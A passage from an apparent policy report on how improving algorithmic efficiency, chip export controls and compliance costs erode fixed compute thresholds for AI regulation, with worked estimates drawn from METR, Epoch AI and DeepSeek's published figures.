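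Part of that gain depends on the new run being larger. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at a constant scale is 2.5-fold. The two estimates are fairly close because the methods are only a year apart and compute has only tripled. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods across a period in which the compute used to train notable models grew more than a millionfold, so scale could affect their results far more.

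Davidson considers the case where compute stays the same, but assessing a threshold requires knowing how little compute the new methods need to match the old model. If the saving keeps shrinking at the same rate for smaller runs, extending Davidson's numbers downward implies that the 2026 methods would need about 5 x 10^24 FLOP to match the 2025 model, a 2.1-fold gain. A regulator who took the company's 3.3-fold figure at face value would expect the compute for a fixed capability to halve every seven months rather than every eleven.

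The bias that Davidson considers small for his own question could therefore be considerable for this one. It could also grow, because each further gain lets developers reach the same capability with a smaller run, and methods that need scale help less in smaller runs. His numbers are only illustrations, and he urges companies to publish the real ones. He has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains per year and guesses that companies calculated them using the method that gives the higher figure.

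### What pretraining loss leaves out

OpenAI released measurements of pretraining loss in November 2026, as part of a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use this loss to set common safety limits. It reported the loss under another name, log-perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

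Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI data for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the code better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

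A larger run lowers loss just as a better method does, so algorithmic efficiency is not necessarily rising seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the jump. gw's explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of accumulated research, and then used its spare compute for larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right but thinks any other explanation would have to be more convincing. The timing fits, and if the explanation is right, the steep part of the curve partly reflects one company catching up and may not last.

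In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and the sample of code is small. He still believes the improvement is real.

Pretraining loss also leaves out what developers do to a model afterwards. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

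On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. Based on their average k, a developer who kept GPT-4o's methods would have needed about 80 times as much compute to match o3. Using the k of each Llama family instead gives estimates from about 40 to almost 500 times. Ho and Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a much smaller gain, with the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute. Even a tenfold gain is more than two years of progress at the 2.55-fold yearly rate for reaching GPT-2's loss.

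Reinforcement learning uses compute of its own, which the EU and the American states count toward their thresholds, so the saving in legally relevant FLOP is smaller than these multiples by an amount outsiders can't calculate. But reasoning models also use far more inference compute on each answer, and the thresholds don't count inference.

### A faster pace since late 2025

METR has also looked at efficiency inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

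Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

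*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help with research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

If compute didn't cause the acceleration, better methods presumably did, and a change in their pace has a large effect on the FLOP needed for a given capability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a sixfold yearly fall in compute would become 36-fold if methods improved twice as fast, and about 12-fold if they improved 1.4 times as fast. These figures are not forecasts, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. It also concerns how fast the best models improve, whereas a threshold's durability depends on how quickly smaller training runs reach an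 old level of capability.

The speedup that METR credits to AI assistance may instead reflect Anthropic's delayed gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, and each company has sped up only once, by about the same factor.

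Other work supports the first half of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had found a 1.95-fold acceleration in early 2024, though their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and its remark about late 2025 allows for causes other than AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot test whether the cause is reinforcement learning or AI assistance. The difference matters for a fixed threshold. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the compute needed for a given capability is falling faster than before but the rate should settle, whereas AI assistance could keep raising the rate as the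 assistants improve.

### How much of the gain came from demand

None of these estimates shows how much of the progress would have happened without heavy demand for AI. Research staff, computing budgets and revenue all grew over the same years, and better methods also helped create the demand. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem in their study of drugs by using changes in demand that came from an ageing population, which new drugs had not caused. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for algorithmic efficiency.

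The timing suggests that some of the largest gains did not require demand from paying users. Image-recognition networks became 44 times as efficient before 2020. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published its Chinchilla results in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both laboratories belonged to a rich company that expected AI to be valuable, so there were commercial motives, but there was no mass market for chatbots yet.

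In the NanoGPT contest, a more recent example, contestants cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026 using the same eight Nvidia chips, according to 4o4-ai's summary of an analysis by METR. That is about 6.5-fold a year for a model that has no customers. Some of the speedup comes from running the chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce FLOP. Contestants also borrow published ideas, some of which came from companies responding to demand.

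Demand may have raised measured efficiency without causing any new invention. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, a company that uses revenue or investment to fund larger training runs gets more out of a 2017 design. The trend studies count this gain as algorithmic progress, but it doesn't help a developer match an old capability with a much smaller run, so this part of demand's effect would do little to erode a compute threshold.

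METR's 80% doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic needs a lot of inference compute to run AI systems as research assistants, and revenue and investment pay for it, so a share that METR assigns to AI could be partly an effect of demand. To separate the effects of AI and demand, researchers would need to know how much Anthropic would have spent on AI assistance if fewer people had wanted to buy its products.

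## Whether scarce chips and the thresholds themselves push developers toward efficiency

American export controls are AI's closest equivalent to the ageing population in Acemoglu and Linn's study of drugs, because they changed developers' incentives for strategic reasons that had little to do with training methods. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, so Chinese developers faced a shortage that their American rivals did not. If scarcity affects the direction of research, as the price effect predicts for an input with no good substitute, Chinese companies should have become unusually good at training with few FLOP. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese developers also learn from American papers and had stocks of chips from before the bans. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough detail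 to check the prediction.

### What DeepSeek's V3 took to train

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted to comply with the export rules. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024.

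An outsider can estimate the FLOP with a common rule of thumb. For each token (a short word or part of one) in the training data, a model does about six operations per active parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

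6 x 37 billion x 14.8 trillion = 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) rounds to 3 x 10^24. DeepSeek's engineers give a figure of 250 billion operations per token in a later paper, which implies 3.7 x 10^24. Either way, V3 took about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase used 6.1 x 10^23 FLOP, though it had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step. Even with a second phase of the same size, the total including V3's training is about 4.5 x 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

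### What the slower chips changed

Nvidia barely reduced the H800's performance on AI arithmetic. It mainly slowed the links between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe how they designed the model and the training software around the slower links. A mixture-of-experts model has to send each token's data to several experts, which sit on different chips. DeepSeek put the experts into eight groups, one per server, and limited each token to at most four servers. It also sent data while the chips were computing, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although its network could have connected 16,384.

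These measures save time and money but hardly reduce the FLOP, and an 8-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just as a 16-bit one does. The mixture-of-experts design did reduce the FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times as many as V3. Google researchers had published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, five years before the export controls.

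Slow links make mixture-of-experts models harder to train. Epoch AI calculated that if all the traffic had gone over the network between servers, one of several necessary exchanges would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. It estimates that even with DeepSeek's workarounds, the chips reached only 23% of their rated speed. So the export controls made the most FLOP-saving part of V3 harder to use, and much of DeepSeek's ingenuity went into recovering the speed lost to slower links. V4, built in 2026, kept the mixture of experts but dropped the limit on how many servers a token could visit.

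### Ahead of the trend or on it

Many people nonetheless credit the chip shortage with driving efficiency gains. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as part of how China adjusted to the export controls, through compute-efficient models and better software. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to learn to do more with less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

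In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, so he expected a three- to fourfold saving from progress alone and roughly another twofold because V3 was somewhat weaker, or about eightfold in total. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, an eighth is about $4 million to $6 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure.

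Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. He also doubted that the shortage had been severe. He cited press reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and used only a small part of them for V3.

For FLOP, the general efficiency trend is a better explanation than the chip shortage. Developers who had learned to economise under pressure should have pulled ahead of others, but Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. The shortage may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have been further behind without it. The trend may also be partly induced, because American companies pay a lot for compute too and want to pay less.

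In 2026, after years of controls, DeepSeek was still putting its efficiency gains into a bigger training run, as Amodei had said companies would. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, for which the rule of thumb gives 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP. That is three times V3's total and just under the EU's threshold. For V3, the rule gave 11% less than DeepSeek's own count. A correction of that size would put V4 over the threshold, at about 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP, before any later stages of training. V4's clearest efficiency gains were in inference. When it works with a million tokens of text, each new token takes 27% of the FLOP that its predecessor needed.

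The capability gap has also stayed about the same. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier, close to the seven to ten months that Amodei gave for V3. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, but CAISI included private tests that a developer cannot train for. The steady gap suggests that the shortage neither set off exceptional progress in methods, which should have narrowed the gap, nor left Chinese companies badly short of compute, which should have widened it, though both may have happened and cancelled out.

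Low prices do not show that Chinese developers found a cheaper way to train, as some have inferred, because prices depend on inference costs and profit margins. R1 was almost 30 times cheaper than o1, and Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup. More recently, CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a popular text ranking at a much lower price. Rankings can also overstate a model's abilities. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks, which are closer to the dangers that thresholds are meant to catch.

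### How much compute it takes to invent a better method

The export controls show what one group of companies did with fewer chips, but not which discoveries a shortage would have prevented. To study that question, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips where he could. Nine of the innovations took negligible FLOP because they are faster ways of doing exactly the same mathematics and need only a brief test.

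He then found that a cap at roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the papers. The table applies other caps to the figures in his catalogue.

| Cap on total FLOP per innovation | Innovations under the cap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 | 100% |

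Every innovation in the catalogue took less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold to develop. Limiting a laboratory to eight H100 chips would have ruled out about half of them, mostly methods for spreading one training run over many chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow the search for better algorithms in China.

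A count of innovations gives each one equal weight. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, took 4 x 10^19 FLOP and would have fit under the strictest cap in the table. The Chinchilla scaling rule and DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts took more than 10^23 each and would have exceeded every cap but the loosest. Researchers under a strict cap could have invented the Transformer, but they might not have learned how much better it gets at scale.

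The estimates are also too low in one respect, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large runs that confirm a method works. The failed experiments could be a big omission, since Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Researchers with a tight compute budget would waste less of it, though. The compute behind new methods has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine methods that needed almost none, and Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap or shortage that did little damage in the past could do more then.

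His catalogue bears on the disagreement that Whitfill and Wu left open, over whether research depends on experiments near the size of the largest models. Judging by these papers, inventing a method usually doesn't require such experiments, which favours their finding that staff can substitute for chips. Confirming that a method works in a huge run may still require them.

The data can't show whether a shortage redirects research, because all 36 innovations date from a time when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett thinks strong caps might shift effort toward methods that take little compute to develop and help most in small runs. Sanderson and colleagues offer some support. They trained small language models at two sizes and found that the methods they had classed as useful at any scale gave a combined gain equivalent to using up to 3.5 times the compute. The methods they expected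 to help only at scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. A developer with few chips would therefore keep the first group and drop the second.

Together with the catalogue, this suggests that a moderate chip shortage would affect which methods researchers pursue more than whether they find any, and that it would favour the small-run methods that most weaken a fixed threshold. This is still a prediction, though, and DeepSeek, the best real example, instead responded to its shortage by working harder on a method whose benefits appear at scale.

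### Does a threshold add to the pressure?

Compute thresholds also discourage the use of compute by attaching legal duties to it. In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that this would backfire. When a law applies to companies above a certain size, their desire to grow counters their desire to avoid the law. But companies already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball concluded that governments should stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models.

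How much a threshold adds to a developer's incentive to save compute depends on the cost of compliance relative to the cost of compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million. Suppose that crossing either the European or the Californian threshold costs a developer $1 million in staff, testing and paperwork. A method that halves a run from 2 x 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP saves $70 million in compute, and escaping the Californian duties adds about 1.4% to that saving. Halving a run from 2 x 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP saves $7 million, and escaping the European duties adds 14%. If compliance costs $10 million, the threshold adds 14% in California and 143% in Europe.

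A developer without a better method could simply train a smaller model. With the profit formula used earlier for a single developer, cutting compute to a fraction t of the preferred amount loses

training bill x [(1 - t^b)/b - (1 - t)]

When b is 0.3, a developer that cuts its run by 10% loses an amount equal to only 0.4% of the original bill, because the last few FLOP are worth barely more than they cost. Cutting the run in half loses 13% of the bill. The table shows the largest run that a developer would shrink to stay at the threshold.

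| Cost of compliance | Largest planned run worth shrinking to 10^25 | Largest planned run worth shrinking to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.7 x 10^25 | 1.2 x 10^26 |
| $10 million | 3.9 x 10^25 | 1.7 x 10^26 |

The compliance costs are assumptions, and actual costs vary by company. Ball notes that the largest developers already test their models heavily, so the law adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. California also imposes its heavier duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, for which $1 million is a small sum. On these numbers, Ball is right about the direction of the effect, but it is weak at 10^26 FLOP and stronger at 10^25, where a run is cheap enough for the paperwork to matter. Neither threshold gives a developer preparing a run of 10^27 FLOP much reason to change its plans.

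Economists have measured this kind of avoidance most carefully in France, where many labour laws, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff, begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found far more firms than expected with just under 50 employees, and far fewer with just over. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

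So a modest burden can change the behavior of firms close to a legal limit. But the French burden partly grows with each worker, whereas a safety framework costs about the same for a run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP as for one of 10^27, so only developers near the threshold have an incentive to stay under it. Unlike the French firms, an AI developer may be able to stay under the limit and still sell an equally good product. This is the strongest part of Ball's case, but a frontier developer usually wants the better model it could train with the saved FLOP.

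Some of the French firms may have only reported being small. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy and colleagues compared different official records of the same firms and attributed much of the pile-up to under-reporting. AI developers may be tempted to under-report too, because they count their own FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let providers estimate the total if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An honest developer can therefore report 9 x 10^24 FLOP for a run that used more than 10^25.

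### Work that leaves the count

Developers can also keep a model's capability while moving some of the work out of the compute that counts toward a threshold. How much they can move depends largely on what the law counts. A recital in the EU AI Act's preamble counts compute for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the guidelines follow the same principle. California's law counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but it doesn't name synthetic data.

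Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If a developer trains a model entirely on text from one with ten times as many active parameters, generating the text takes over three times as much compute as the training. Counting both gives a total more than four times as high as counting the training alone, so a model could be above a threshold if the law is read to include generation and well below it otherwise.

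Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder for a compute threshold to capture. To make the final R1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning samples from an earlier version of R1. By Epoch AI's figures, the examples contained about 6.4 billion tokens, and two passes through them would take about 3 x 10^21 FLOP. The first reinforcement learning phase alone had taken 200 times as much. Anyone who obtained the same examples could skip that phase. Counting the compute used to generate the examples would add almost nothing, because most of the compute went into training the model that wrote them. The recital's list doesn't mention the teacher's training, and if the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer probably doesn't know how much compute that training took.

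The largest gap in the thresholds is that they ignore inference. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP to pretrain by the rule of thumb, a quarter of what the larger model took. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash scores similarly to the larger model on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to think longer, though it still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of users would pay for that extra thinking on every answer, and may prefer to train a bigger model. Someone who needs only a few good answers, for example for a cyberattack, would spend little on it.

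## How fast a fixed threshold erodes, calculated and checked against real models

Better methods wear a compute threshold down even if no developer shrinks a run to avoid it or moves work out of the count. Suppose a capability needed T FLOP when legislators set the threshold, and algorithmic efficiency has since grown by a factor of g every year. After t years the same capability needs

T / g^t

If T is 10^26 FLOP and g is 3, the capability needs 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 x 10^25 after two. The compute needed falls tenfold when g^t reaches 10, which takes 1/log10(g) years.

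### From October 2023 to December 2026

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026. The table follows a capability that needed exactly 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed the order. The values of g are the measured rates from earlier in this report, plus a round value of 3.

| Yearly gain, g | Where the rate comes from | Years to lose a factor of ten | FLOP needed by December 2026 |
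|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Fixed pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3.1 | 1.0 x 10^25 |
| 2.55 | Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 5.5 x 10^24 |
| 3 | Round middle value | 2.1 | 3.3 x 10^24 |
| 6 | Fixed capability score, most capable models | 1.3 | 3.9 x 10^23 |
| 9 | Fixed capability score, most efficient models | 1.0 | 1.1 x 10^23 |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls to the European threshold, a tenth of the American one. At g = 3 the capability needs about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, and at g = 6 about a ninth of that. The EU threshold also erodes. A capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, when the EU adopted the Act, needs about 7 x 10^23 by December 2026 at g = 3 and 1.4 x 10^23 at g = 6.

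The result depends on the start date. California's legislators copied the federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP in September 2025. At g = 3, a run of that size with the methods of that month matched a run of about 8 x 10^26 FLOP with the methods of October 2023, so California's threshold was already about eight times as permissive as the federal one was in October 2023. Measured only from its adoption, California's threshold has had little more than a year to erode.

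### When new methods help less in smaller runs

The formula applies the same g to every run, although some methods help much less in small runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

A simple way to allow for this is to assume that half of the logarithmic gain disappears at small scale, so g becomes its square root. A threefold yearly gain then becomes 1.7-fold, and losing a factor of ten takes about 4.2 years instead of 2.1. A sixfold gain becomes 2.4-fold, and losing a factor of ten takes 2.6 years.

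One half is a guess, but other figures suggest it is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain was about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels and perhaps 20-fold in tiny runs, which is 37% as large on a logarithmic scale. Extending Davidson's other example downward, from a company's reported 3.3-fold gain to the 2.1-fold gain for matching its old model, gives 62%. Patel and Han found gains of up to 1.9-fold a year, mostly from better data, in runs of only 10^19 FLOP, which suggests a smaller loss.

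With the gain halved, the 2023 capability would still need 1.8 x 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 at g = 3, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, and 6 x 10^24 at g = 6, which is below it. So for that threshold, the dispute over small runs matters about as much as the dispute over g. It matters less for a 10^26 threshold, because the compute needed falls below that in either case.

### What a slowdown in demand would do

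The yearly gain depends on how much research AI companies can pay for, and the revenue that funds this research has grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

Spending on compute has kept rising. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

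There are early signs that the pace is easing. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. That revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, only slightly more than the $65 billion Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. You and Bye's article for Epoch AI also sets out the general case for a slowdown, in which revenue growth falls from threefold a year to twofold, then 50%, then 20–30% as products mature.

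Jones's equation can isolate this effect. In the long run, it has efficiency, A, growing at λ/h times the growth rate of research effort, E, with both rates logarithmic. Suppose that effort has grown fourfold a year, like Anthropic's compute bill, and efficiency threefold. Then λ/h is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79, well inside the interval that Tadepalli estimated. If effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, which matches the 50% stage of the slowdown, the yearly gain in efficiency would settle at 1.5^0.79, or about 1.4-fold. A fixed threshold would then take about seven years, instead of two, to erode by a factor of ten.

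But this is a steady-state result, so the gain would not drop to 1.4-fold at once. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency (A) is k x E^λ / A^h, where E is research effort. When growth in effort slows, E^λ starts to grow more slowly than A^h, and the growth rate of A falls gradually over several years. The fourth column of the table shows the solution for λ = 1, which assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. The first factor of ten takes much less time than the later ones.

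| Yearly growth of research effort | Long-run yearly gain, g | Years to lose a factor of ten in the long run | Years to lose the first factor of ten after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

With λ at 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated work, the 4.4 years in the last row shrink to 3.3. An AI bust would therefore do little to protect an existing threshold for roughly one parliamentary term, and it can't undo the erosion that has already happened.

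The row for 2.5-fold growth may be the most realistic of the slower cases, because chip production limits how much compute the whole industry can buy. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers have outgrown the total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their share can still grow. But going from half to all of it would give them only one more doubling, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

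Compute spending is also a crude measure of research effort, because some of it serves customers and because researchers matter too. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the number of employees grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With Anthropic's annual growth rates of 2.4-fold for staff and fourfold for compute, effort grows about threefold a year. On that basis λ/h would be 1. If growth in effort slowed to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would also grow 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 5.7 years.

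Neither version includes research done by AI systems. If staff and chips grew 1.5-fold a year and AI assistance also raised their productivity 1.5-fold a year, effort would grow 2.25-fold a year. With λ/h at 0.79, a fixed threshold would then erode tenfold in 3.6 years. If methods everywhere improved twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the same erosion would take about one year.

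How far AI can replace spending is in dispute. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli replies that when AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments. When he counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, more of the recent acceleration depends on budgets, and a slowdown in demand would do more to preserve a threshold than it would under METR's estimate.

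### Testing the formula on GPT-4 and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's published numbers let us test these rates on actual models. We start with GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* as probably the first training run to exceed 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

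DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4o, which scores 1.77, or 0.17 more than GPT-4. With their average k of 0.168, a developer who kept GPT-4's methods would have needed e^(0.17/0.168), or 2.8, times as much compute to gain that 0.17, which comes to at least 2.8 x 10^25 FLOP. By DeepSeek's own count, V3 took 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP. The compute needed for this level of performance therefore fell at least 7.4-fold in 21 months, or about threefold a year. If GPT-4 took 2 x 10^25 FLOP, it fell more than fourfold a year.

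V4 allows a simpler comparison, because it took roughly 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, close to the minimum for GPT-4. Almost all of the difference between the two models must then come from methods. CAISI judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier in 2026, which puts it roughly level with or ahead of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025. o3's score of 2.51 is 0.91 above GPT-4's, and e^(0.91/0.168) is about 225. A 225-fold gain in three years is sixfold a year. With the values of k from the individual Llama families, the yearly rate could be from 4.6-fold to more than twelvefold.

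The rise from about 3 to about 6 is consistent with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving between the two DeepSeek models, though this is only a rough test. The V4 calculation leaves out the compute for its later training stages, which somewhat overstates the gain. Both calculations also take k from Ho and colleagues, so they are not fully independent of the sixfold estimate in the first table.

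On the same scale, the 2023 threshold corresponded to a score of at most 2.0, above GPT-4o and well below o3. No model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the order came out, but a tenfold larger run with GPT-4's methods would have added 0.168 x ln 10, or 0.39, to GPT-4's score. DeepSeek has since trained and openly described a model beyond the capability that 10^26 FLOP represented in 2023, using about a tenth of the compute.

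### Claude models below the line

Anthropic has since reported something similar. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same that day, adding that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that some of the models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported both statements in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

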